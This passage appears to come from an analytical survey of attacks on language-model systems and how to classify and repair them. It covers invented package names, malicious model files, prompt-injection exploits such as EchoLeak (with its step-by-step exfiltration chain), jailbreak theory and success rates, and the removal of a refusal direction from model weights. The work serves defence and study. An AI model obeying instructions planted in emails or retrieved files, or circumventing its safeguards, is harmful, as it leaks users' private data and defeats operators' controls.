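|---|---|---|
| Spracklen and colleagues | Commercial models from 2023–24 | 5.2% |
| Spracklen and colleagues | Open models from 2023–24 | 21.7% |
| Churilov | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6% |
| Churilov | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.1% |
| Churilov | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.8% |
| Churilov | DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.8% |
| Churilov | GPT-5.4-mini | 5.0% |
| *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses* | Eight models, Python only | 24.7% |

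DeepSeek V3.2 is an open model, so the old gap between open and commercial models seems to have closed among the strongest models, but it remains for small ones. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses* found that nearly half the packages named by a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model did not exist.

These figures depend a good deal on how they are measured. Churilov's rates fell by about a fifth when a new version of the paper checked names against the live registries and stopped counting correct code as an error. Correct code had been miscounted because Python programs often load a package under a different name from the one used to install it. The ranking of models can also change with the method. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest rate per package mentioned but the lowest per answer, 2.2%, because it gave no usable code for almost a third of the questions.

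All five of Churilov's models invented the same 104 names, which would be especially useful to an attacker. Together these names appeared 2,699 times in 199,840 answers, or about 26 times each. An attacker who registered a typical one would therefore reach at most one in 7,700 answers to questions like these. That is a low rate for one developer, but coding assistants answer many questions and registration is free. However, the registries' rules block some of the names.

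So far, attackers do not seem to be rushing to register invented names. Of the 2,282 names that Churilov checked, 25 (1.1%) had a package about six months later, and at least one of those packages contained malware. Researchers may have registered some of the others to keep the names from attackers. Churilov's list of shared names became public by accident, and the names on it were no more likely to get a package than the rest, though the main comparison could have detected only a large rise, from 1% to about 10%. The models also suggested at least 23 names of malware packages that the registries had already removed.

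Checking that a package exists stops working as a defence once an attacker has registered the name. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) found that half of the names their detector flagged as suspect already belonged to packages on PyPI, mostly poor imitations of well-known projects. Churilov's figures exclude such names, because a name counts as invented only if no package had it when the model wrote the answer. A successful attack would therefore lower the measured rate of invented names.

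Giving the models relevant information to consult while they write helps more. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses*, this cut the rate of invented Python packages from 24.7% to 11.5%. Some methods that change how the model picks its next token made the problem worse.

### Programs hidden in model files

A malicious model file attacks the computer that loads it. Developers have long saved models in Python's "pickle" format, which can contain instructions that Python runs as it opens the file. Code hidden there runs before the model processes any input, so the model's training cannot stop it. Unlike a poisoned model, the model in such a file may have normal weights and work as advertised. Formats that store only numbers and their labels, such as safetensors, prevent this attack, although the software that reads them can still have flaws.

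Attackers use the add-ons around models in the same way. *Malicious Claude Code Extension Served in Cursor Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) describes a fake Claude Code extension in the marketplace of the code editor Cursor. The extension gathered information about the computer and tried to open a hidden outside connection. It used the name of a well-known assistant, but the attack would have worked just as well with another kind of fake extension, such as a calendar.

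### What still works when the model is deceived

Filters that look for planted instructions are a poor last line of defence. Maloyan and Namiot cite tests of six detectors that had reportedly let through less than 12% of attacks. Attacks adapted to each detector got through 78% to 93% of the time. Isolation, permissions and review, unlike filters, don't depend on recognising the attack.

| | Injected command | Hostile code suggestion | Hostile model file |
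|---|---|---|---|
| **Isolation** | Limits the damage to the sandbox | Protects the developer during testing, but not the people who later run the code | Limits the damage to the sandbox |
| **Permissions** | Block tools and data that the task doesn't need | Can restrict installation to approved packages | Limit what the loading program can reach |
| **Review** | Stops the command if it comes before execution | Catches unfamiliar packages if someone checks them | Can reject file formats that run code |

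**Isolation** means running the agent in a container or a separate virtual machine. If Rehberger's target had done this, the calculator command would have run there instead of on the developer's computer. The attacker could still read or damage anything inside the container or virtual machine, including the project and any passwords stored with it.

**Permissions** work best when they depend on whose text the model has read. David C recommends a rule from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. Under this rule, once Brightwell's assistant had read a forum post, it could do only what a forum member can do, so a line planted in the post could not reach the order database. The assistant would also be less useful, because it couldn't read the forum and then look up an order in the same session. Maloyan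 and Namiot cite a system called CaMeL that controls what each source of data may influence. It achieved provable security on 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a standard test for agents, which gives some idea of how much usefulness is lost.

**Review** has to happen before an action takes effect, but VS Code showed users edits that it had already saved. Review also depends on people paying attention, and the VS Code team observed that users were turning on automatic approval "without thinking deeply enough about the consequences". Asking users once, before the agent reads anything, is better. VS Code can open an unfamiliar folder in a restricted mode that disables Copilot's chat until the user chooses to trust the folder.

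Even a careful review of a plugin or package covers only the version reviewed. Developers can "pin" that version so that later changes don't reach them, but this works only if the software enforces the pin. *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports a flaw in Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI that let the owner of a plugin's repository replace a pinned plugin with malicious code without the user clicking anything.

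Waiting before installing a new version gives other people time to find malicious code in it. GitHub (2026) announced a two-hour delay before VS Code automatically installs new versions of extensions. This delay would not have applied to the tampered version of Cline, which was an npm package. Two hours would also have been too short, because Cline took about eight hours to replace that version.

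## Attacks that circumvent policies

An attack circumvents a policy when it gets the system to do something that a rule in force forbids. Suppose Brightwell refunds only machines under warranty. A customer circumvents that rule by talking the assistant into a refund even though its records show that the warranty has run out. If a planted forum post instead convinces the assistant that a nine-year-old machine is still covered, the attack isn't circumvention, because the assistant follows the rule but applies it to false information.

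### Whose rule failed

The rules for Brightwell's assistant come from three places. The laboratory trained the model to refuse certain requests, and Brightwell wrote instructions in the system prompt. Software outside the model can also check messages or block actions. For example, a filter might stop any reply containing a street address, and the payment system might reject refunds above €100. An attack can break one kind of rule and leave the others intact.

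| What the customer gets | Developer's trained refusals | Operator's instructions | Outside filters and limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on rigging a coffee machine to injure its next user | Broken | Intact, since the question is about coffee machines | Intact |
| Help with a history essay | Intact | Broken | Intact |
| A refund command for €150 | Intact | Broken | Intact, so no money moves |
| His own address, spelled so that the filter misses it | Intact | Intact | Broken |

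Only the first of these is a jailbreak. The last is harmless, but it shows that a filter can fail even when everything else works.

Commercial models have the same layers. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026), a review of Anthropic's system card (a developer's safety report on a model), explains that the two products are the same model, except that Fable has classifiers on top. A jailbreak that works on Mythos might therefore fail on Fable. A filter can also redirect a request instead of refusing it. According to Anthropic, when the classifiers on the earlier Fable 5 detect a cybersecurity request, they pass it to an older model, Opus 4.8. An attacker who overcomes Fable 5's refusals but not its classifiers therefore gets only a response from Opus 4.8.

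Testers need to remove some layers of protection to find out which ones are blocking attacks. OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute versions of its models without certain guardrails, and switched off some protections during testing so that the institute could probe the rest.

Public claims about jailbreaks are often less clear about which layer failed. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker announced a prompt-only jailbreak soon after Fable 5's launch, and that Anthropic replied it was not a real jailbreak. Outsiders can't judge such a dispute until both sides name the rule that allegedly failed.

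### Two ways for safety training to fail

In *Jailbroken*, an influential paper on why jailbreaks work, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed that safety training fails in two ways. They tested 30 prompting methods, including controls, on GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. The main test used 32 harmful requests adapted from the model developers' safety tests. They read the replies themselves and counted any on-topic answer as a success, even if it was inaccurate.

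They called the first failure **competing objectives**. Training rewards a model for several things at once. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of GPT-4, the quantity that training maximised was roughly

(score from the preference model) − β × (drift from the earlier model) + γ × (fit to ordinary text)

where β and γ set the weight of the last two terms. Safety enters only through the first term, which also rewards helpfulness. An attacker can therefore look for a situation in which refusing would score badly on everything else.

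One of their attacks made the model begin its answer with an agreeable phrase that a refusal rarely follows in ordinary text. GPT-4 then answered 22% of the harmful requests, compared with 6% when the opening was a neutral greeting. Another attack imposed style rules that prohibited the usual wording of a refusal. It succeeded 25% of the time, but never when the rules were reversed. These controls show that the attacks' success depended on the content of the added instructions.

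The second failure is **mismatched generalization**. A model's safety training covers a much narrower range of text than the rest of its training, so the model can understand kinds of requests that it never learned to refuse. Wei and colleagues wrote requests in Base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters and digits. GPT-4 answered 34% of them, while GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 3% and gave unclear replies to 91%, mainly because it couldn't read the requests.

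Greater ability had thus created a weakness, but GPT-4 was not more vulnerable than GPT-3.5 Turbo to every attack. The best-known role-play attack worked on 97% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo and 75% of requests to GPT-4. Wei and colleagues concluded that scale alone would solve neither problem, and that safeguards need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect, since a filter can't flag a request written in an encoding it can't read.

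The two failures often occur together. The strongest attack on GPT-4 combined several techniques and succeeded 94% of the time, while its main components succeeded only 22% to 38% of the time when used alone. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) builds on this idea by combining techniques that a model can resist individually to push it beyond what its safety training covers.

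This evidence for the two causes is indirect, because Wei and colleagues acknowledge that they could not inspect the training of GPT-4 or Claude. Their experiments show that someone guided by the theory can design successful attacks. This supports the theory well but doesn't rule out other explanations.

### A third weakness, and a mixed class

Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues (2025) turned this theory into a classification in *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*. The classes correspond roughly to regions defined by three sets of training data: P is all the text the model learned from before alignment training, H is the examples of helpful answers in the alignment data, and X is the examples of harmful ones.

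| Class | Region | Typical attack |
|---|---|---|
| Competing objectives | H ∩ X, where an answer is both helpful and harmful | A harmful request with a second, acceptable purpose |
| Mismatched generalization | P outside both H and X | A request in a rare language or a cipher |
| Lack of robustness | Parts of X with too few examples | Small changes of wording, or a meaningless string added to the request |
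| Mixed | More than one of these | Fiction combined with a cipher |

The third class, which is the main addition, covers requests that the model has learned to refuse, but so unreliably that a small disturbance changes the outcome. In principle, the fix is to train on more examples of the same kind, whereas a gap in the training requires new kinds of examples. But the line between no examples and too few is a matter of degree, and nobody outside the laboratory can see where it lies.

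The classification also still depends partly on the search method. Peláez-González and colleagues put PAIR, a program in which one model keeps rewriting a request until another answers it, under competing objectives. They put TAP, which explores a tree of such rewrites, under lack of robustness, although either program could find either kind of prompt.

Researchers disagree about how to explain attacks that make a model's reply open agreeably. Someone who controls the software around a model can write the start of its reply directly. Peláez-González and colleagues classify this as mismatched generalization in the output, because safety training seldom covers replies that have already begun badly. Wei and colleagues attributed a similar attack, which works through instructions, to competing objectives. Both explanations could be true of the same reply. Distinguishing input from output is still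 useful, because a filter on the user's message can't detect a change made to the answer.

### Playing one norm against another

Developers train models to be helpful, honest and harmless. These norms conflict when they require two things that a model can't do together. The philosopher Raphaël Millière argues in *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* that exploiting such conflicts is the most effective kind of jailbreak and the hardest to prevent.

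A customer might tell Brightwell's assistant that the company sent his machine to another buyer by mistake, and that he needs her address to collect it before a family party. Helping him and protecting her privacy would conflict even if the story were true. Other attacks make one of the norms seem irrelevant, such as by presenting the request as fiction in which nobody could get hurt.

A good human employee would weigh the two duties and probably find a third option, such as contacting the other buyer. Millière claims that ordinary alignment training gives models no such process. It strengthens separate tendencies to help and to avoid harm, and which one prevails depends on the wording of the request. Con artists exploit the same conflicts in people, who are more vulnerable when rushed or overloaded.

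Millière's account overlaps with competing objectives but is narrower, because those objectives include the pressure to continue a text plausibly, which is not a norm. If Millière is right, the remedy is also different, because models need to reason about which norm matters more in the case at hand, and more examples of refusals won't be enough.

Early reasoning models offered limited support for that remedy. DeepSeek R1 sometimes noted a safety concern in its written reasoning and then complied anyway. In other cases it set out the forbidden material in its reasoning, then refused in its final answer. These were individual demonstrations, reported without success rates. OpenAI's o1, which learned to reason about written safety rules, still failed against 28% of attacks in one test of the most effective techniques. Both models are now old, and their failures don't rule out better reasoning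 as a defense.

Millière points out that models can usually spot an implausible story when asked about it, and that plausible stories work too. He offers this in reply to the objection that models fall for these stories because they don't notice how absurd they are. His reply seems right, but the success of plausible stories points to a limit of his own remedy. If a policy allows pharmacists to have certain information, even a model that reasons perfectly may give it to a user who falsely claims to be one. The model would be applying the policy correctly to a false claim, so the fix is to check whether the user is a pharmacist.

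### A direction for refusal

These theories describe training and behaviour. Researchers with access to a model's weights can also look for refusal inside the model. At each layer, a model represents each token as an activation, a list of thousands of numbers that one can picture as a point in a space with as many dimensions.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. For each model they averaged the activations on 128 harmful requests, did the same for 128 harmless ones, and subtracted:

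r = (average on harmful requests) − (average on harmless requests)

The result is a direction, pointing from where harmless requests tend to lie towards where harmful ones do. They could then remove that direction from any activation x:

x′ = x − (x · r̂) r̂

Here r̂ is r scaled to length one, and x · r̂ measures how far x extends along r̂. In two dimensions with r̂ = (1, 0), the activation (5, 2) becomes (0, 2).

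When Arditi and colleagues removed the direction, the models stopped refusing most harmful requests. Adding it made the models refuse harmless ones, and one generated a warning that yoga could be dangerous. The direction therefore has a causal effect on refusal. Permanently removing it from a model with 70 billion parameters cost less than $5 in computing. Removal hardly changed scores on mathematics and general knowledge, but a system prompt could greatly reduce its effect on refusal in some models.

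Someone who can only send text can't do any of this to a closed model, but text can still affect the same signal. In one small model, adding a meaningless string to harmful requests made the activations look much like those for harmless requests. Arditi and colleagues tested only one string and warned that their findings might not apply to the largest commercial models. They also left open whether the signal represents refusal or something related, such as danger.

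Zhao and colleagues later found one direction for harmfulness at the end of the user's request and a separate one for refusal at the markers that follow it, as *Minionese* (2026) summarises. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) used both directions to compare successful jailbreaks of Llama-3.1-8B just before the model began its reply.

| Attack | Harmfulness signal | Refusal signal |
|---|---|---|
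| Giving the model a persona | Present | Suppressed |
| Rewording by another model | Suppressed | Present |
| Hiding the request in computer code | Suppressed | Suppressed |

The first row looks like competing objectives, since the model detects the harm and helps anyway. The third looks like mismatched generalization, since the model doesn't detect the harm at all. In the second row, the model complied even though the refusal signal was present, so that signal can't determine by itself whether the model refuses. With the persona and the rewording, both signals became strong again while the model was writing its answer, too late to stop it. When Chua and colleagues trained the two signals to activate together, the average success rate of four attacks fell to less than a quarter of its earlier level on both main models.

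Other researchers dispute that there is only one refusal direction. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for directions by optimisation instead of averaging. They found several that work independently, and cones in which every direction controls refusal. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, compared 11 kinds of refusal and non-compliance, including replies to incomplete requests and to requests beyond the model's abilities. These had clearly different directions, but adding any of those directions made the model refuse more requests of every kind, including harmless ones. Removing the safety direction nearly eliminated safety refusals, but the model still declined about 30% to 50% of the requests that were incomplete or beyond its abilities.

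Describing refusal as "a single direction" oversimplifies how models represent it, but still predicts fairly well how easily someone with the weights can change it. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) again found that adding or removing such a direction had the expected effect, on both open-ended and multiple-choice questions.

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, removed the refusal direction from OLMo-3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Refusals fell from 25% to zero, but the model's moral judgements barely changed. Refusal in OLMo-3 therefore seems to depend on a narrow signal of harm rather than on most of what the model represents about morality, which is close to what Millière means by shallow alignment. However, the full causal test covered only one model, and refusal in Llama seemed to depend on broader moral content.

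### Fixed tests and attackers who adapt

Many published jailbreak rates come from a fixed set of attacks. *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested seven methods on 510 harmful tasks. GPT-4 Turbo was more consistent, while DeepSeek's models partly resisted some automated searches but were more vulnerable to handwritten prompts, so a different mix of methods would have changed the gap between the models.

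An attacker can choose a method that works better than average. Wei and colleagues' results on their 32 requests look very different depending on how one summarises them.

| Share of harmful requests answered | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Average over 28 attacks | 32% | 17% |
| Best single attack | 94% | 84% |
| At least one of the 28 attacks | 100% | 100% |

Claude was almost twice as safe as the other model according to the first row of the table, but the two were equally vulnerable according to the last. Claude resisted every role-play attack, though an attacker could choose another method. It also refused a harmless request presented as role play.

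Extra attempts help less than they would if the attempts were independent. On a second set of 317 requests, the three best attacks succeeded against GPT-4 93%, 86% and 86% of the time. If their failures had been independent, all three would have failed on only about 0.1% of the requests. They all failed on 4%, so some requests were harder to get answered whichever attack was used.

Attackers who adapt their methods to the results they see are an even harder test. GPT-5, released in August 2025 with a new kind of safety training, scored about as well as its predecessors on a standard set of jailbreaks. But several groups reported jailbreaking it, according to SC Media's *GPT-5 jailbreaks reported despite OpenAI’s new safety-training method*.

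Independent experts have continued to jailbreak newer models. The UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, meaning one method that works across many requests. Such a method matters more than a single success because the attacker only has to find it once. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the jailbreak produced forbidden cybersecurity content for every malicious query OpenAI supplied, including in long tasks with tools. The institute then found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing before the launch of GPT-5.6, some within hours, according to the security company Penligent, citing OpenAI's system card. OpenAI blocked the specific attacks, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

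Developers report progress with more recent models. GPT-6 Astra resists jailbreaks much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, even during long tasks, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*. Anthropic found no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity for Fable 5.1. It also found that Mythos 5.1, the version without the added classifiers, gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, but that the safety instructions in the system prompt of Anthropic's chat service improved its behaviour.

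A statement that testers found no jailbreak means little unless it includes how long they looked. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that testers needed about five hours to jailbreak one model on a narrow category of biological requests and about ten minutes on other harmful categories. The speaker attributes the difference to companies' investment in protecting a few subjects. A system card can therefore be accurate in describing a model as robust even while users are posting offensive output from it.

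Without a common measure, governments have little basis for comparing models. In June 2026 the US government disabled Fable 5 over jailbreak weaknesses, and it lifted the restrictions on 1 July. Forkast reports that GPT-5.6 received a broad release even though its weaknesses may have been more severe. Publishing how many hours of expert work each jailbreak took, and which protections were on at the time, would make models easier to compare.

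### Do the other routes reduce to this one?

Some would say that policy circumvention is the general category, and that bias, misinformation and code injection are ways of achieving it. Counting only violations of rules that are in force doesn't fully answer this objection, because developers' rules are now very broad. Developers train models to be honest and to give retrieved documents no authority. A chatbot that repeats a planted false story has broken the first rule, and a coding agent that follows instructions in a stranger's file has broken the second.

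In the GitHub Copilot attack, the model followed instructions in a source file. This circumvented a policy if the model had been trained not to follow such instructions. But the attack also depended on Copilot being able to edit its own approval settings, which is a separate fault.

The argument is weaker for false information, because a model can't recognise a false statement the way it recognises a request for malware. Even if Brightwell's assistant followed every rule it was able to apply, it would still pay out because of the forum post about the ten-year warranty, and a malicious model file would still run its code before the assistant read any text. In both cases the attacker breaches the system without any refusal rule failing.

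The refusal experiments slightly support the argument. When Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction, accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 percentage points in the largest model of each family. Some TruthfulQA questions concern conspiracy theories and stereotypes, which are close to subjects that models refuse. Resisting falsehoods and refusing requests therefore overlap somewhat, but the drop was small given that the models had lost nearly all their refusals.

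The label also affects how a company responds. If Brightwell recorded the warranty payouts as policy failures, it might train or instruct the assistant to refuse more claims. Honest customers would then lose refunds they were owed, and the false post would still be on the forum.

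## Attacks that combine routes or fit none

In January 2025 researchers at Aim Security worked out how to steal a business's internal data by sending an employee an email. The employee didn't have to click on anything. The flaw, EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), was in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using the emails and files its user can read.

### How an email made Copilot leak

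Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct the attack from public accounts:

1. The attacker emails the employee. The text reads like an ordinary request to a person, so Microsoft's classifier for planted instructions lets it through.
2. Later, the employee asks Copilot about something at work. Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents, and the model follows the instructions in the email.
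3. Those instructions tell Copilot to put the most sensitive details it can see into a web address, and not to mention the email. Copilot's software removes outside links from answers, but it misses links in a less common notation.
4. The address is supposedly that of an image, so the employee's program tries to load it as soon as the answer appears. The data leaves with that request.
5. A browser rule blocks images from unapproved sites. But a Microsoft Teams service on the approved list will fetch other addresses on request, so the attacker routes the request through Teams.

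Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, a month before Aim Security published it, and reported no sign that anyone had used it against customers. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5.

ShadowLeak, another flaw from 2025, worked similarly on ChatGPT's Deep Research, an agent that could read a user's Gmail and browse the web. Instructions hidden in an email got the agent to visit a web address that contained data from the inbox. The request came from the service's servers, so the victim's employer might find no trace of it on its own computers. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier Copilot flaw that hid inbox data in a link, but the user still had to click it.

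### Which route did EchoLeak take?

Bias, misinformation and code injection don't fit this attack. Copilot wasn't choosing between options, so there was no skewed judgement to correct. It didn't have to accept a false claim either. Reddy and Gujral's sample wording gives compliance as the reason for secrecy, but Copilot only had to follow the email's instructions, whether or not it accepted that reason. The image address was not a hostile program. The employee's software loaded it as designed, and a sandbox with web access would have sent the same request.

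The attack counts as policy circumvention only because it got past three filters that were in force. Without those filters, stealing the data from Copilot would have been easier, but the attack would not fit any route. Whether an attack fits a route should not depend on how much the defender did to prevent it.

The model's training to ignore instructions in retrieved text could also count as a rule, but then every indirect prompt injection would be policy circumvention. Classifying the attacks that way would also suggest more of the same training as the repair, which is the least reliable option.

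Several more specific repairs would each have stopped this email:

| Repair | What the attacker could still do | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| A better classifier for planted instructions | Reword the email | Some honest emails blocked |
| A link filter that recognises every notation | Look for another way to send data out | Little |
| Taking the Teams service off the approved list | Use a link that the employee has to click | Some previews stop working |
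| Keeping outside email out of answers about internal matters | Try to get the text into an internal document | Copilot can't combine a client's email with the client's file |

The last repair seems the best for sensitive files, because it doesn't depend on recognising an attack. Reddy and Gujral write that EchoLeak "fails by design" under this rule, but their table of defences marks the rule as failing against the automatic leak. The text is right, because an email that never enters the context can't instruct the model. Reddy and Gujral didn't reproduce the attack or test any defence, so the table is theoretical.

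EchoLeak therefore relied on two conditions that the four routes don't cover. Copilot followed instructions in text from an outsider while it had access to private files, and its answers could send data to an outside address. Removing either condition would have stopped the attack.

### A false manager, a broken rule and a command

EchoLeak is also hard to classify because it has several steps. Reddy and Gujral assign them to five of the ten risks in OWASP's list for language-model applications, from prompt injection to overreliance.

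The system prompt lets the assistant look up only the logged-in customer's orders. A customer tells the assistant that he is Brightwell's head of IT and is testing the order system. This leads the assistant to break the rule and write a query for everyone's orders, which the order system runs. In the GitHub Copilot flaw, a real example of such a chain, a planted instruction led to a changed setting and then to a command.

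Any one of four repairs would have stopped the customer:

- **Checking a fact:** the assistant confirms with the IT department that he works there.
- **Correcting a judgement:** the assistant applies the rule to senior staff as strictly as to anyone else.
- **Enforcing a rule:** the order system itself returns only the logged-in customer's orders.
- **Isolating execution:** the assistant can only supply an order number to a prewritten query, so the customer can't fetch everyone's orders at once.

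The repair test therefore gives this attack all four routes. Brightwell could record it in three ways.

| Record | Possible entries with four routes | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| One label | 4 | Every repair but one |
| Several labels | 15 | The order of the steps |
| A sequence of steps | 149 | Easy counting |

(The last figure lets two routes share a step, as the false claim and the deference do here, but doesn't let a route recur.)

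If each incident gets one label, the totals add up to 100%, but each category's share depends on which step of the attack Brightwell labels. Labeling by the first step would count a hundred incidents like this one as false information, while labeling by the last step would count them all as code injection. A manager who saw only the totals would pay for a staff-directory check in the first case and a safer database connection in the second.

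Giving an attack several labels avoids that choice, but it can make different attacks look the same. Suppose a malicious plugin runs on an employee's computer and switches off the filter that hides customers' addresses. The attacker then uses that computer to plant a false notice, signed by a director, telling the assistant to release the addresses. This attack would get the same four labels as the attack by the fake head of IT. But checking who is on the other end of the chat would not stop it, because the attacker got in through the plugin.

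A **sequence** preserves this difference. It also shows how often each step works. Suppose 1,000 people try the head-of-IT story. The assistant believes 500 of them and sets the rule aside for 200 of those, and the order system runs 180 of the resulting queries:

500/1,000 × 200/500 × 180/200 = 18%

Halving any of the three rates would halve the total, so Brightwell can't choose which step to fix from the rates alone. But a customer who wraps the request in fiction, or a stranger who plants instructions on the forum, also relies on the last step, in which the order system runs a bad query. Fixing that step protects against all of these attacks, while confirming the customer's job stops only people who lie about it.

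The second and third rates count only attempts that passed the previous step. Rates from separate tests may not multiply this way, because one attack can change the odds of another. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) cites research in which poisoning a model's training data made it easier to tell whether a given text had been in that data. It also cites work in which a backdoor made it harder to copy a model by querying it.

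A sequence seems the best record where the evidence allows one, because Brightwell can reduce it to a set of labels or a single label, but can't recover the order from either. The main difficulty is that investigators often don't know the order, or can't agree on where one step ends and the next begins. Damianakis and Psounis use several labels in their taxonomy of prompt injections. This suits their material because they classify the attack text itself, and the techniques in one message often work together rather than in turn.

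### The Binance theft

In October 2026 hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The company published its findings on 3 November. Muncaster (2026), in *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist*, and AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026) relay the following account:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| June | Engineer A, who worked on Binance's wallets, clicked a malicious search advertisement and installed a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program for installing other software. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the passwords and keys, but the hackers had learned who worked on the team. |
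| September | A fake recruiter interviewed engineer B, who downloaded an "assignment" onto a work computer. It ran hostile code during setup. |
| 20 October | The hackers used B's computer and an internal AI tool to take control of the computers of A and a third engineer, C. On A's they found a token that allowed its holder to deploy software. |
| 29 October | Working from C's computer with credentials stolen from A, the hackers deployed a program that started the transfers. |

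The transfers continued for nearly four hours. Binance froze about $2.85 billion of the assets and has since rebuilt the AI tool and its access controls. The FBI blames a North Korean group, but North Korea denies the accusation.

Neither article explains how the hackers used the AI tool, so the route of this step is unclear. If they planted text containing instructions that the tool followed, the step resembled EchoLeak. If they gave it instructions through B's account and it did only what B was allowed to do, they did not manipulate the model, and the fault lay in what the tool let B access. If they altered the tool's software, the step was ordinary hacking. The rebuilt access controls fit the second explanation, but a company would probably review access after any of the three.

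Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*, goes further than these findings and blames staff who have AI write their software. The evidence is that engineer A was trying to install an AI coding tool in June when the advertisement led to the tampered Homebrew, but an advertisement for any other developer tool would have worked just as well. The tampered Homebrew gave the hackers the team's names, but Binance replaced the computer, and the intrusion that led to the theft began with B's job interview.

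The day before Binance published its account, Ana Maria Constantin (2026) reported in *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft* that security experts believe North Korean hackers use AI to research targets and deceive people. The experts were describing the hackers' general habits, and Binance's findings neither confirm nor rule out that the hackers used AI this way in this theft.

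Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, makes a narrower argument in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*. Apart from the internal AI tool, Segal sees only familiar methods: a poisoned installer, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and a permission that was too broad. "None of it required a model," Segal says. This matches Binance's account. Segal adds that running the assignment in a disposable virtual machine would have prevented the entire attack. It would have stopped the September attack, but the hackers already knew who worked on the wallets and could have tried someone else. Binance had blocked 57 suspected North Korean attacks that year.

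Requiring a second person to approve deployments would probably have been a better single repair, since it would also have protected the wallets from a hacker who got in some other way. Neither repair involves a language model. The false job offer deceived a person, and the hostile code ran on engineers' computers, so filing the whole theft under misinformation or code injection would inflate any count of attacks on models. Only the step on 20 October belongs in such a count, and its route should stay "unknown" until Binance explains it.

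### A request that never ends

Some attacks only try to make a system do too much work. Suppose a customer asks Brightwell's assistant to compare every manual on the site with every other one, and to recheck each result before continuing. The manuals are public and the request contains no false claim or hidden instruction, but it can take a lot of computation because an agent usually has to reprocess its whole context at every step.

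If the context starts at c tokens and each step adds a more, the model reads a total of

n·c + a·n(n − 1)/2

tokens over n steps. With 5,000 tokens to start with and 2,000 added each time, one step costs 5,000 tokens and 50 steps cost 2.7 million. At an assumed price of $3 per million tokens, the request costs Brightwell about $8, and a thousand such requests cost about $8,100. Storing and reusing earlier computation would lower the bill. The requests may also slow the assistant down for everyone else.

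The attack works because nothing limits how much work one customer can demand. A cap on steps or tokens per request would stop it, and few honest customers would notice. None of the four routes covers this attack. Brightwell had no rule against long requests, so there was none to circumvent, and each database query the assistant wrote was harmless on its own.

### Would two more groups be enough?

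The obvious way to fill these gaps is to add "data extraction" and "service disruption" to the list. Both names describe what the attacker achieves, and they closely match confidentiality and availability, two of the three headings that *Trust No AI* uses to sort prompt injections by their effect. Each would also contain attacks that need quite different repairs:

| Outcome | Attack | What it relies on | Repair |
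|---|---|---|---|
| Data extraction | EchoLeak | An assistant that obeys outsiders' text while it can see private files and send data out | Keep the text away from the files, or block the way out |
| Data extraction | Getting a model to reproduce private text from its training data | Text that the model has memorised | Remove private text before training |
| Data extraction | An order enquiry that makes the assistant's query fetch other people's records | A database that runs whatever the assistant writes | Isolate execution |
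| Service disruption | The endless comparison of manuals | No limit on work | Cap the work per customer |
| Service disruption | A query that erases the order table | A database that runs whatever the assistant writes | Isolate execution |
| Service disruption | A planted notice that Brightwell has closed, so the assistant turns customers away | A false claim that the assistant accepts | Check the company's records |

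Half of these attacks already fit a route in the original grouping. If Brightwell added the two outcomes as groups, it would have to file the stolen records under both code injection and data extraction, so the totals would count the same attack twice. The two queries would also end up in different groups, although the same fix stops both.

The other three attacks support adding new routes, but these should be named after what the attacks rely on: a model following instructions in outsiders' text, memorising training data, or doing unlimited work. The first is the most serious omission. It covers EchoLeak, ShadowLeak and the résumé containing an instruction to rank its owner first. Some attacks now grouped under policy circumvention would also move to it.

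Sorting by repair can therefore accommodate the hard cases, but only with more than four routes, and there is no obvious reason to stop at seven. Wang and Luan put attacks that copy a model by querying it in a separate class. If such an attack needs many ordinary questions, a cap on use per customer would hinder both it and the endless comparison, so the two might share a route even though one is theft and the other is disruption. If it needs only a few questions, a cap won't help and it needs its own route.

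## How published classifications compare

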